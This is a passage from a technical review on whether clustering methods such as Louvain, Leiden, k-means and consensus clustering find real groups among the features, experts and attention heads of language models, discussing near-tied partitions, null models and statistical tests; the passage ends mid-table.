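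The real networks had many near-tied partitions, while the null models, which kept each region's number of links and approximately its total link weight, had very few. A real network's partitions still differed substantially, but they were much closer to each other than those of its null model. The number of near ties is therefore a poor measure of how weak the structure is. Rubinov and Sporns also varied the amount of structure in artificial networks. Networks with four perfectly clear groups had about one partition, random networks had fairly few, and networks in between had the most.

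The number of groups explains why this is consistent with the claim that clear groups create ties. Merging two of four equal groups lowers the score by about 2/16 = 0.125, far too much for a near tie. With 20 groups, merging two can lower it by 0.005 or less.

Some groups of brain regions recurred across the near-tied partitions and across sites. The links that fell inside a group in more than 90% of cases formed four sets of regions, including one with the primary visual area. But 41 of the 112 regions belonged to none of these sets. A single Louvain run would have assigned all 41 to groups without showing that their placement was uncertain.

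### Why families of algorithms disagree

Suppose that 101 features respond to the years 1900 to 2000, and that each has links only to the years just before and after it. Modularity is highest when this chain falls into about ten groups, which someone could easily label as decades. But the chain has no breaks, and shifting every cut by five years lowers the score by only 0.004. K-means, asked for four groups, would return something like four quarter centuries. A density-based algorithm would return a single group, because it separates groups only where the data thin out. None of these results is a failed search. They differ because each family of algorithms has its own definition of a good group:

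| Family | What makes a good group |
|---|---|
| Modularity | More links inside it than chance predicts |
| K-means | Members close to the group's center |
| Density-based, such as HDBSCAN | A dense region with sparser regions around it |
| Spectral | Few links to the outside, relative to its size |
| Flow-based, such as Infomap | A random walk along the links tends to stay inside it |

*TopoMap* (2025), a study of grouping software test inputs, notes that k-means assumes roughly spherical groups, while density-based methods allow irregular shapes. K-means also puts every feature in a group, even one that fits none of them, whereas HDBSCAN can leave such features ungrouped.

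These differences can be large. *SAFe* (2026) compared algorithms for sorting unfamiliar objects in images. On the same data, and with settings tuned by grid search, the density-based algorithm DBSCAN put everything into one group, while the related HDBSCAN produced too many groups. Merging similar items step by step worked best, but the paper cautions that other methods might do better with other data or settings. In *Community detection in small-sample ordinal regimes* (2026), a benchmark for expert surveys, Louvain, Leiden and spectral clustering gave much the same groups, while Infomap split one of them in two. The study interprets the split as a real bottleneck between two related themes. This is plausible, since Infomap looks for bottlenecks, but the split could also reflect a tendency to produce smaller groups.

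Could a better definition of a group satisfy everyone? The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no clustering method based on distances can meet three requirements that all sound reasonable:

- *Scale invariance:* multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups.
- *Richness:* every possible partition is the right answer for some set of distances.
- *Consistency:* if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move farther apart, the groups stay the same.

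Richness, consistency and scale invariance conflict. Richness requires that some set of distances puts every point in its own group. Consistency requires every point to stay on its own when any of those distances increase. If the method returns two groups for a second set of distances, those distances can all be multiplied by the same number until each exceeds the corresponding distance in the first set. Scale invariance then requires the same two groups, but consistency requires every point to be alone.

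A method can meet any two of the requirements. An algorithm that merges the closest points first does not satisfy richness if it stops at a fixed number of groups, or scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance. Connected components with a fixed similarity cutoff are a form of the fixed-distance version, which is why their groups depend heavily on the cutoff.

One reply to Kleinberg is that consistency is too strong a requirement. Moving the points of a group closer together can turn it into two tight clumps, and a sensible method should then be free to split it. Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David responded by placing requirements on the score of a partition instead of on the algorithm's output. Under their requirements, such a change must not worsen the old partition's score, but another partition may improve more and end up with the better score. A scoring method can meet all of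 their requirements at once. Another reply is to fix the number of groups in advance and require richness only for partitions with that many groups, which also removes the contradiction.

The replies show that clustering can follow coherent rules, but not that only one set of rules is good. Kleinberg's theorem doesn't show that groups are unreal either, because very well-separated groups can satisfy many definitions at once. Good and colleagues noted that nobody yet knew whether such impossibility results also applied to graphs.

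### Weak structure or a different question?

When two algorithms with the same objective produce different groups, their scores help explain why. If one partition scores clearly higher, the other algorithm stopped searching too early, and the disagreement isn't evidence about the features. If both score about the same, the researcher needs other evidence to choose between them.

Algorithms can produce different groups even when they optimize the same objective. Good and colleagues compared Louvain with two versions of simulated annealing on a network from the syphilis bacterium, using all three to maximize modularity. Partitions from the same method resembled each other more than they resembled those from other methods, because each method tends to reach a different set of high-scoring partitions. A researcher who ran each method only a few times could mistake this for a difference in how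 the methods define a good grouping.

When two algorithms have different objectives, their raw scores aren't comparable, but one can score each partition by the other algorithm's objective. If the k-means groups have much lower modularity than the modularity groups, and the modularity groups are much more spread out around their centers than the k-means groups, the algorithms find different kinds of groups, and each partition may be good by its own algorithm's definition. If both partitions score well on both objectives but still differ, the data don't determine which features belong together under either definition.

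It also matters which features change groups. In the ring, all 1,860,498 partitions keep the cliques whole and differ only in which cliques they combine, so the disagreement is no reason to doubt the cliques themselves. But with the year features, almost any two neighboring years can end up in different groups.

Some features may also switch groups because they belong in more than one. Shilov and colleagues point out that each Leiden partition assigns a neuron to a single group, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms. If its links to two groups are about equally strong, the seed may determine which group it is placed in. Rubinov and Sporns likewise interpret some of the disagreement in their brain networks as overlap between groups. Both groups can then be real, even though the partition incorrectly shows them as having no members in common.

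### What studies of AI models have varied

The most thorough check of this kind on a language model concerns experts rather than features. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. To test how well groups of experts survive further training, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, linked experts that often handled the same tokens and grouped them with Louvain, separately for each layer. One training method gently held the router near its original behavior, while another pushed it to use all experts equally.

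They measured survival by the NMI between the groups before and after training, then varied the share of links they kept. After training on mathematics, the results were:

| Links kept | Router held near its original behavior | Router pushed toward equal use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.043 |
| 10% | 0.634 | 0.547 | 0.087 |
| 20% | 0.493 | 0.393 | 0.100 |

The cutoff changed the level of agreement far more than the training method did, but the order of the two methods stayed the same. Replacing Louvain with Leiden changed no value by more than 0.009. Four clustering seeds produced a spread of 0.031 on average and 0.050 at most. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of seed doesn't invalidate their comparison. This is convincing for the larger gaps, but with 5% of links, the gap of 0.043 is smaller than the largest spread, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.729,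 which is 0.023 below the gentle method.

In the sweep, Lee and colleagues compared partitions from before and after training. They did not compare partitions of the same graph from different seeds, which is the comparison that matters most for judging whether the groups are real. Two seeds could group the experts quite differently and still give the same NMI across training. The graphs were also small, with 64 experts per layer, and Lee and colleagues kept the resolution at γ = 1.

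*Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026) compares ten Leiden seeds on three datasets. GraphRAG turns documents into a graph and uses the graph's communities to find text for a language model's answers. The average ARI across seeds was 0.94, which is high. But on a dataset of podcasts, the largest group had between 780 and 1,069 nodes, depending on the seed. The sets of nodes retrieved for the language model had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.73 between seeds. So the ARI for a whole partition can be high even when the particular group someone wants to use changes a lot.

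There is less evidence for SAE features. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* repeated k-means with ten seeds and reported that purity barely changed (standard deviation 0.0019), but did not report how well the ten partitions agreed with each other. The study's standard procedure also keeps the best of 20 random starts in each run, which removes much of the variation between seeds. No published study seems to vary both the clustering seed and the algorithm on the same SAE features and report how well the groups agree.

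Some feature studies have no clustering seed to vary. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked features in neighboring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. They removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens and took the connected components as groups. The groups for China were identical whether the prompt asked for its capital or its currency. This is evidence that the groups don't depend on one question, and it is more informative than rerunning the clustering, which would give the same connected components every time. But it doesn't test the choice of algorithm or the cutoff of 0.9.

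## Combining many partitions into one

When clustering runs with different random seeds give different groups, a researcher can combine the runs instead of picking one. This is called consensus clustering, and most versions start by counting how often the runs put each pair of features in the same group.

### From many runs to one partition

Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, describe a procedure that works with any algorithm that accepts weighted links:

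1. Run the algorithm on the graph many times, with a new clustering seed each time.
2. Build the co-assignment matrix. Its entry $D_{ij}$ is the share of runs that put nodes $i$ and $j$ in the same group.
3. Set every entry below a threshold τ to zero. If this would cut a node off completely, keep its strongest link.
4. Treat the matrix as a new graph, with the entries as link weights, and run the algorithm on it just as many times.
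5. Stop if all these runs agree. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new partitions.

One round was typically enough for stable results.

In the ring of 30 five-node cliques, suppose half the runs return one of the two best pairings and half return the other. Two nodes from the same clique are then grouped together in every run, nodes from neighboring cliques in half the runs, and all other pairs in none. A threshold above 0.5 removes every link between cliques and leaves 30 separate pieces, which any algorithm will find. Consensus recovers the individual cliques, which no single run returned, because the runs differ in which neighboring cliques they merge.

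With a threshold τ of 0.5 or lower, the procedure makes things worse. Two neighboring cliques have 25 pairs of nodes between them, each with weight 0.5, for a total of 12.5. This is more than the 10 inside a clique, and modularity on the new graph is highest with seven groups of four or five cliques each. So τ works like a second resolution setting. It should also be somewhat above 0.5, because in 20 runs one pairing might turn up 12 times and the other 8, and a threshold of 0.55 would then return the more common pairing instead of the cliques.

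Lancichinetti and Fortunato tested the procedure on artificial networks of 1,000 and 5,000 nodes with known groups, using four algorithms and 150 runs per network. The consensus matched the known groups better than the average individual run. The gain was especially large for a fast greedy algorithm that does poorly on its own. But when the groups were well separated, and so should have been easiest to find, this algorithm's runs mostly agreed on a wrong partition, and the consensus was wrong too.

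They also repeated the whole procedure 20 times on two real networks, one from a worm and one of physics papers. In nearly every comparison, the 20 consensus partitions agreed with each other more than the 20 highest-scoring single partitions did. A method that put every node in one group would also be perfectly stable, so they checked that the consensus stayed close to the runs it combined. Unless τ was too high, the consensus was often more similar to those runs than the runs were to each other. The consensus usually doesn't have higher modularity than the best run, and they did not intend it to.

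The threshold τ is hard to choose. Lancichinetti and Fortunato got the best results for Louvain with a low τ, while Jeub, Sporns and Fortunato (2017), in *Multiresolution Consensus Clustering in Networks*, did best with a high τ using a similar algorithm on the same kind of network. Both teams had built their networks with known groups, so they could check which threshold worked best. Nobody can check this for features, because their true groups are unknown.

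### Faster, simpler and multiscale versions

The co-assignment matrix has an entry for every pair of features, so it quickly becomes too big as the dictionary grows. In *Fast consensus clustering in complex networks*, Tandon, Albeshri and colleagues (2019) count only pairs that are already linked in the graph and some pairs that share a neighbor. The second group is at most about as large as the first. With Louvain, this method was as accurate as the full procedure, and it handled a million nodes in a few hours.

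Another approach looks for the median partition, the one with the smallest total distance to all the runs. Hussain, Halappanavar and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Median Consensus Clustering in Complex Networks*, measure distance by counting the pairs that one partition joins and the other separates. For a candidate partition, the total distance is then proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{pairs together}} (1 - D_{ij}) \;+\; \sum_{\text{pairs apart}} D_{ij}$$

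Joining a pair lowers this sum if more than half the runs joined it. The median is therefore a majority vote on every pair, adjusted where the votes conflict (for example, most runs may join A with B and B with C, but not A with C). It needs no τ, but only because its definition fixes the cutoff at one half.

Hussain and colleagues also combined 38 partitions from 14 different algorithms, which varied so much that the 2012 procedure never converged. On artificial networks with clear groups, their median was closer to the true groups than the results of the other methods they tried. They had first grouped the 38 partitions by similarity and kept only the largest set, which works if most of the algorithms are right. They may not be, because algorithms that share an objective also share its biases.

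Jeub and colleagues combine runs across many values of γ. They compare each entry of the matrix with what unrelated partitions would produce, and split groups further only if the split is statistically significant. This replaces τ with a significance level, which is easier to choose. In one test at γ = 1, where at least 80% of the links led outside the known groups, their method returned no groups, while the 2012 procedure returned groups essentially unrelated to the known ones. However, their method needs many runs to detect small groups, and in almost all the artificial networks it reported intermediate levels that didn't exist.

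### When the runs disagree too much to average

Averaging makes sense if the runs are noisy versions of one answer. Peixoto (2021), in *Revealing Consensus and Dissensus between Network Partitions*, compares a consensus of conflicting answers to the mean of a distribution with two peaks, which may fall where there is little data. Peixoto divided 100 nodes into four groups at random, many times, and computed the consensus in three ways. The first method returned a single group, the second returned four groups that looked like one more random division, and the third returned more groups as the number of partitions grew. A reader could not tell from any of these results alone that the partitions had nothing in common.

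Peixoto instead sorts the partitions into camps and reports each camp's share of them. For a network of political books that people bought together, 100,000 sampled partitions fell into 11 camps, and the largest held only about 23% of them. The most probable partition belonged to the third-largest camp. One of the consensus methods combined parts from different camps into a partition with very low probability, which Peixoto calls a "Frankenstein's monster". Kirkley and Newman (2021), in *Representative community divisions of networks*, also sort partitions into sets of similar ones, and pick one partition from each set to represent it.

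Peixoto sampled partitions in proportion to their probability under a statistical model, so a set of similar partitions that makes up 23% of the sample has a probability of about 23% under that model. Louvain doesn't sample partitions this way. If 70% of its runs produce similar partitions, those partitions may simply be easier for Louvain to reach.

Rival partitions can also differ less than they seem to. In *Consistency of community structure in complex networks*, Riolo and Newman (2019) argue that most high-scoring partitions are different arrangements of the same "building blocks", sets of nodes that nearly always stay together. In a ring of 20 cliques, the most probable partition they found had only five groups, but it kept every clique whole. They then searched for the blocks that carry the most information about the sampled partitions, with a penalty for using more blocks, and got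 exactly the 20 cliques. For the characters of *Les Misérables*, they found eight blocks. Each of four high-scoring partitions was a combination of these blocks, with at most seven characters out of place.

Peixoto asks why the method doesn't return the blocks as groups if they are real. Perhaps they aren't the kind of group the method detects, or perhaps it merges groups too readily. A statistical model that merges less readily finds the correct groups in Riolo and Newman's artificial examples, but in the network of political books it found eight groups that differed slightly from the earlier model's blocks. Modularity is known to merge groups too readily, so someone who finds blocks in a feature graph can raise γ and check whether the blocks appear as separate groups.

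### Reading the matrix for one group

Most claims about features concern one group, and for these the co-assignment matrix is more useful than the final partition. Suppose that many runs on a feature graph give these entries:

| | Espresso | Latte | Mug | Green tea | Black tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Espresso** | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Latte** | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Mug** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
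| **Green tea** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Black tea** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The espresso and latte features are the core of a coffee group, because every run puts them together. The mug feature is a doubtful member, because it joins them in 60% of runs and, say, a group of kitchenware features in the rest. Every run also puts the two tea features together, but only some runs group them with the coffee features, so the runs differ on whether coffee and tea are one group or two. With τ = 0.7, the consensus would separate coffee from tea and, by the rule for stranded nodes, keep the mug feature attached to coffee. The resulting partition would not show that 40% of runs had put the mug feature elsewhere.

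*Community detection in network neuroscience*, a 2020 review, warns that some nodes may have no clear consensus group, even though the usual procedure gives them one. *Enhancing Stability and Assessing Uncertainty in Community Detection through a Consensus-based Approach* (2024) addresses this by giving each node a coefficient, its average rate of co-assignment with the nodes in its group. The method also returns no partition if none of the runs passes a validity check. But it discards the runs that least resemble the others before computing the coefficients, so they can make the groups look more certain than the full set of runs would.

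The matrix records only pairs, so it can't show whether two mergers happen in the same runs. Suppose that coffee and tea merge in half the runs, and that a group of French features and a group of Spanish ones also merge in half the runs. The runs fall into two camps if the mergers always happen together and four if they happen independently, but the matrix is identical in both cases. Telling these cases apart requires comparing whole runs, for example by computing the adjusted Rand index for every pair of runs and checking whether the runs fall into sets that agree internally but not with each other.

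### A hundred runs on a language model

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, applied consensus clustering to Llama 2 and two related models. They grouped modules (the individual weight matrices in each layer) rather than features. For each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, they removed the weights that mattered least and recorded how much of each module remained. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled the cognitive skills the questions required, using a list of 53 that included planning and working memory. Two modules were strongly linked if they mattered for the same skills.

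Bhandari and colleagues ran Louvain 100 times on the resulting network, built the co-assignment matrix and applied hierarchical clustering to it, which merges similar items step by step. This greatly reduces the influence of the clustering seed, but not of an earlier random step. The network was so dense that the researchers first thinned it with a randomized method, which they say gives a different network each time. Because all 100 runs used the same thinned network, they don't test how much the groups depend on the thinning, or whether another chatbot's skill labels would have led to the same groups. It is also unclear whether γ varied, since the supplement describes repeated runs on the same network while a figure caption mentions several resolutions.

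The researchers linked the modules by their skill profiles, so their finding that the groups have significantly different skill profiles is only weak evidence that the groups are real. A more independent test gave evidence against the groups. When the researchers fine-tuned only the modules of the group that best matched a task, the weights changed more than when they fine-tuned randomly chosen modules, but accuracy was not significantly better. The random modules were of the same type and only one or two layers away, so they may have done similar work. Even so, combining a hundred runs into a consensus did not show that the groups matter for the skills assigned to them.

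### Is agreement evidence of structure?

Agreement between runs may mean little, because they can all return the same wrong groups. In the original ring of cliques, the runs disagreed and consensus found the right groups. Adding a second link between every other pair of neighboring cliques makes the connections alternate between one link and two. The cliques are still obvious, with 10 links inside each, but at γ = 1, modularity rises most when each clique merges with the neighbor to which it has two links. Every Louvain run that starts by finding the cliques will therefore return the same 15 pairs. All entries within a pair equal 1, so no threshold can separate the cliques.

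Researchers often choose the number of groups by drawing several samples of the data, clustering each, and picking the number for which the results agree best. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) proved that, for large samples, the clustering is stable if the objective has a unique best solution and unstable otherwise. Uniqueness depends on symmetries in the data, which may have nothing to do with the right number of groups. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is not well suited to choosing that number.

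Their proofs cover spectral clustering and center-based methods such as k-means, and they concern new samples, whereas consensus clustering usually reruns an algorithm on one fixed graph. The objection is, if anything, stronger for a fixed graph, because a perfect search would return the same partition on every run if a single partition scored best, even by a tiny margin. Agreement between real runs therefore depends partly on how the algorithm searches, and a more thorough search can increase it without any change in the features.

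The theorem describes very large samples. With limited data, near ties also cause disagreement, so stability can still indicate how clearly the best solution beats its rivals. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that when there is a unique best clustering, instability is limited by the share of the data lying close to the boundaries between groups. Instability in such cases is therefore a warning that many points sit near a boundary. Stability doesn't show that there is a gap, however, as with the elongated cloud that k-means cuts across the middle. They also showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, no guarantee can limit how far the stability measured in a finite sample is from the true value.

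A second reply is that agreement does help to rule out pure noise. Riolo and Newman cite work on random graphs in which the high-scoring partitions had little in common. But agreement only helps if it is measured between the original runs. When Tandon and colleagues made the groups in their artificial networks too faint to detect, the original Louvain runs became less and less alike, but the consensus partitions still agreed almost perfectly. A study that reports only how stable its consensus is therefore omits the more informative number, which is how well the original runs agreed.

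Even that number isn't enough to choose between two methods. On a network of American football games, Peixoto found that a simple statistical model gave one dominant answer, while a more flexible one gave seven distinct answers, typically with more groups. Peixoto warns against preferring the simple model because its results agree more, since it may be too crude to detect groups that are there. Similarly, if γ is lowered until all the runs on a set of features agree, they may agree only because the groups have become so coarse.

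## Whether the same procedure finds groups where there are none

Clustering algorithms find groups even in random graphs, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral) gives the example of a random graph with 200 nodes and about four links per node. An arbitrary division into seven groups would put about 8 links inside each group, but there is typically a division that puts about 36 inside each. That division has a modularity of about 0.5 at γ = 1.

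Such a division exists because a graph can be divided in so many ways that some divisions have many internal links by luck, and the algorithm searches for exactly those. For a sparse random graph of $n$ nodes with $k$ links each on average, Guimerà and colleagues propose an approximation that fits their simulations well:

$$Q_{\text{random}} \approx \left(1-\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\right)\left(\frac{2}{k}\right)^{2/3}$$

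For a random graph of 20,000 features, the calculated modularity is 0.54 with 5 links per feature, 0.34 with 10 and 0.21 with 20. Someone who treats any modularity above 0.3 as evidence of communities would therefore find them in a random graph with 10 links per feature.

### Building a null distribution

The remedy is to run the same procedure on data that lack the structure in question:

1. Make a randomized copy of the data that keeps the properties that shouldn't count as evidence.
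2. Run every later step on the copy, with the same rules for keeping links, choosing γ and picking the best of several runs.
3. Record the same score as for the real data.
4. Repeat this many times with new randomizations.

The scores of the copies form the null distribution. Let $Q$ be the real score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of $N$ null scores, and $b$ the number of null scores at least as high as $Q$. Then

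$$z = \frac{Q-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

The p-value estimates how often the procedure would score this high without the structure. If a feature graph scores 0.42 and 1,000 copies without the structure average 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.004, z is 20 and p is about 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 copies. The difference of 0.08 is a better guide than z to the strength of the structure, because z also rises with the size of the graph.

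Step 2 is easy to get wrong. A researcher who tries six values of γ and reports the best result has to do the same for every copy. Otherwise, the comparison is between the best of six attempts and a single attempt on each copy.

A high score for the whole graph also doesn't validate each group. One dense block of 500 features could lift the score of an otherwise random graph above every null score, and the algorithm would still divide the remaining features into meaningless groups. To check one group, the researcher can compare its density with that of the densest groups of similar size in the copies.

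Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, used Louvain to test whether neurons in GPT-2 XL that strongly affect the prediction of rare tokens form communities. The neurons that help the prediction had a modularity of 0.11, which was not significantly higher than the average of 0.09 for random sets of the same size (p = 0.42). This is weak evidence that communities are absent, because there are only about 15 to 20 such neurons and modularity varies a lot in such small graphs.

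### What each null model excludes

Null models differ in how much of the real data they keep, and so in which mistaken explanation they can exclude:

| What changes | What stays the same | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature has which label | Group sizes, number of each label | The groups match the labels by chance |
| Which features have links | Each feature's number of links | Any graph with these hubs would score as high |
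| When each feature fires | How often each feature fires | The links come from firing rates alone |
| The model's weights | The text, architecture and SAE training | Any network that processes this text would give such groups |
| The model is absent | The text | The groups only show which topics occur together |

**Shuffled labels** are the easiest null to beat. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) grouped the 4,096 units at each layer by how their activations correlate. It then tested whether these groups summarize how changes at one layer affect the next better than 100 random partitions with the same group sizes do. Beating the random partitions shows that the groups are related to the model's computation, but not that they have natural boundaries. The tests of the lobes in Gemma-2-2B, which used shuffled labels and random directions, have the same limit.

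**Rewired graphs** are a stricter test. The researcher repeatedly picks two links, A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B. This keeps each feature's number of links but destroys any communities, and the algorithm then clusters the result. However, a graph with no gaps can still score well above this null. One example is a circle of 300 nodes, each linked to its three nearest neighbors on either side. By the formulas of Guimerà and colleagues, its best partition scores about 0.84, while a random graph with as many links scores about 0.43.

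Comparisons with rewired graphs are also biased in favor of graphs built from correlations. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28. Correlation graphs therefore contain many triangles, which rewiring mostly removes, so they can score higher than the rewired graphs partly because of this constraint.

A null model that keeps too much of the graph's structure can hide real groups. *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble* (2026) compared a network of 100 nodes in five known groups with randomized networks that kept between one and five of its main patterns of links. The real network had significantly more community structure than the randomized ones when they kept up to three patterns, but not when they kept four or five, because those randomized networks had the same obvious groups. A high p-value can therefore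 mean that the null model reproduces the groups, not that there are none.

**Shuffled activations** test whether the links between features could arise by chance. The researcher shuffles each feature's activations separately across texts, which keeps its firing rate, then rebuilds the graph and clusters it. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used a permutation test to select links between SAE features in two models of gene activity in cells. At the first layer of one model, 446,324 of about 10.6 million pairs passed at p < 0.001. Chance would produce only about 10,600, so most of these links are probably real.

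Real links don't guarantee real groups. Leiden divided this model's features into 6 to 12 groups per layer, covering at least 96% of them. Kendiukhov argues that this is not trivial, because random co-activation would give an "undifferentiated graph". But Leiden finds groups in undifferentiated graphs too, and Kendiukhov reports no null test for the groups. Kendiukhov does concede that, with so few groups covering nearly all the features, finding two features together "may be nearly unavoidable".

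Such a test would also have to give the shuffled copy as many links as the real graph. If the cutoff stayed at p < 0.001, the shuffled copy would have about 5 links per feature instead of nearly 200. The formula for random graphs gives a modularity of about 0.55 for a copy that sparse and about 0.05 for one as dense as the real graph. With the fixed cutoff, the real graph could therefore score below the shuffled copy even if it had strong communities.

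Shuffling features separately also ignores differences between texts. Suppose that, of a million texts, half are long and half are short, and two unrelated features each fire in 6% of the long texts and 2% of the short ones. They would fire together in about 2,000 texts, while separate shuffling predicts 1,600. The z-score would be about 10, above the cutoff of 8 that Shilov and colleagues used for neurons. A better null would also keep the number of active features in each text fixed.

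### Random models and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the learned input and output vectors for each token and randomized the rest. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

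A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge where the features fire. In many settings, especially in larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. For the control, they did little better than chance. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find features for individual words. However, features at later layers fired on a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random models they still fired on only one or a few.

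Heap and colleagues tested individual features, but their result also matters for groups. If an SAE on a random model has features for "contract" and "court", these will fire in the same legal documents, and a researcher who counts co-activation by document will probably find a legal group. Anyone who says training produced such a group should therefore cluster the features of a random model too. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues' result as a reason to use random models as controls when interpreting SAEs.

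Researchers can also randomize the dictionary and keep the trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs whose feature directions were held at or near their random starting values, and others whose encoder weights stayed random. In their main comparison, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. If clustering a dictionary with fixed random directions gave the same co-activation groups as clustering an ordinary one, the groups would not depend on the SAE having learned the right directions.

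### Groups from the text alone

Some of a language model's features will fire together only because the words they respond to occur together in text. To test whether this explains a grouping, a researcher can list the tokens on which each feature fires most, then record which texts contain any of that feature's tokens. Clustering these records by the same procedure gives a second partition, and the adjusted Rand index measures how well it agrees with the original. If the two agree closely, the researcher learns little about the model from the grouping beyond which words each feature responds to. No published study seems to have run this control on SAE feature groups.

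Other research suggests that text statistics could explain much of the grouping. Words for closely related concepts, such as "tree" and "plant", tend to occur near each other. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) proved that, under simple assumptions, word vectors built only from co-occurrence counts first separate broad categories, such as animals and plants, and then narrower ones, such as birds and fish. They found much the same pattern in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to predict words, and concluded that this hierarchy need not come from a special mechanism in the model.

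*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) makes a similar argument about manifolds. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that averages over a body of text can account for much of how a word's average representation changes from layer to layer.

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* has the nearest comparison for feature groups. Clustering features by simple counts of nearby tokens reached a purity of 0.854, compared with 0.760 for the paper's more elaborate method. This shows that token counts alone can produce groups this pure, but it isn't a control without the model, because the counts depend on where the model's features fire.

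The model may still use a group that the text alone predicts, because it learned from the statistics of text, and Nava and Wyart call the hierarchy "real and robust". But if a group appears in the control, co-activation can't distinguish a mechanism in the model from a pattern in its input. The lobe for code and mathematics in Gemma-2-2B would probably appear in such a control, because code and ordinary prose rarely share a document. Only an intervention could show whether the lobe's features work together.

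### A test on attention heads

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, define four nulls for communities of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They measured how strongly each head contributed at every token and correlated these strengths across heads. In their main version, they first removed the effect of overall activation size, which can make unrelated heads look similar. They then ran Louvain on the positive correlations at 16 values of γ, with the same clustering seed, and kept the partition with the highest modularity. They built a second graph from the weights, showing how strongly each head could influence later ones.

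The four nulls, each with 10,000 randomizations, are:

- **Scrambled timing:** this keeps how quickly each head's activity rises and falls but removes any coordination between heads. It excludes overlaps that arise only because activity comes in long stretches.
- **Rewired links:** this keeps each head's number of links, and Louvain then runs again.
- **Heads swapped within layers:** this applies to the graph built from weights, and excludes patterns that depend only on which layer a head is in.
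- **Shuffled roles:** this keeps the communities but reassigns the known roles of the heads.

The paper reports results for shuffled labels and for a model with random weights, but not for scrambled timing or rewired links, so it doesn't show whether the communities would have passed those two tests.

In Llama 3.1 8B, attention heads come in sets of four that share some weights. On average, 79.5% of a set fell into the same community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling within layers. None of the 10,000 shuffles reached 79.5%. This shows that the method can detect a known structure. An untrained model's heads would share weights in the same sets, so the result doesn't show that training produced the structure.

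The test on GPT-2 Small is more informative. Earlier researchers had found 26 heads that help the model work out who receives something in a sentence, and had sorted them into seven roles by intervening on them. Li, Han and colleagues compared these roles with their communities:

| Measure | Communities found | Roles shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI with the roles | 0.37–0.41 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
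| Heads in the main community for their role | 81–85% | 66% | 70% |

The ranges cover two ways of computing the correlations. All four comparisons with shuffled roles were significant, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.006. The NMI result is more convincing because the second measure would reach 100% if every head were in one community. The communities carry information about the roles but recover them only partly.

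The modularity was 0.176 in the trained model and 0.008 in the random one. A cutoff of 0.3 would have excluded the trained model's communities, although they match known roles better than chance. But the comparison may exaggerate the effect of training, because the random model had freshly initialized weights and its strongest weight-based link was about 100,000 times weaker than the trained model's. Heap and colleagues found that random models resembled trained ones more closely when their weights were on the same scale. Matching the scale here would help separate what the model learned from the size of its weights.

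### Inferring groups with a statistical model

Peixoto distinguishes descriptive methods from inferential ones. Descriptive methods, such as modularity maximization, search for groups with a chosen property. Inferential methods estimate what process could have produced the graph, and use groups only if they help explain the links.

The standard inferential tool is the stochastic block model, which assigns each node to a group and assumes that the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. A common variant also allows some nodes to have many more links than others. Researchers can choose the groups by minimum description length, which favors the partition that gives the shortest description of the whole graph, including the bits needed to state the partition.

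In a simple version, all groups have the same density of links inside them, and there is one other density for links between groups. Suppose that $n$ nodes fall into $B$ groups, that $L_{\text{in}}$ of the $P_{\text{in}}$ pairs inside groups have a link, and that $L_{\text{out}}$ of the $P_{\text{out}}$ pairs between groups do. Apart from a few bits for stating these numbers, the length is

$$\log_2\binom{P_{\text{in}}}{L_{\text{in}}} + \log_2\binom{P_{\text{out}}}{L_{\text{out}}} + n\log_2 B$$

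The first two terms count the possible ways to place the links, and the last is the cost of stating each node's group. For three of the graphs discussed so far, this gives:

| Graph | Partition | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph of 200 nodes | One group | 2,820 |
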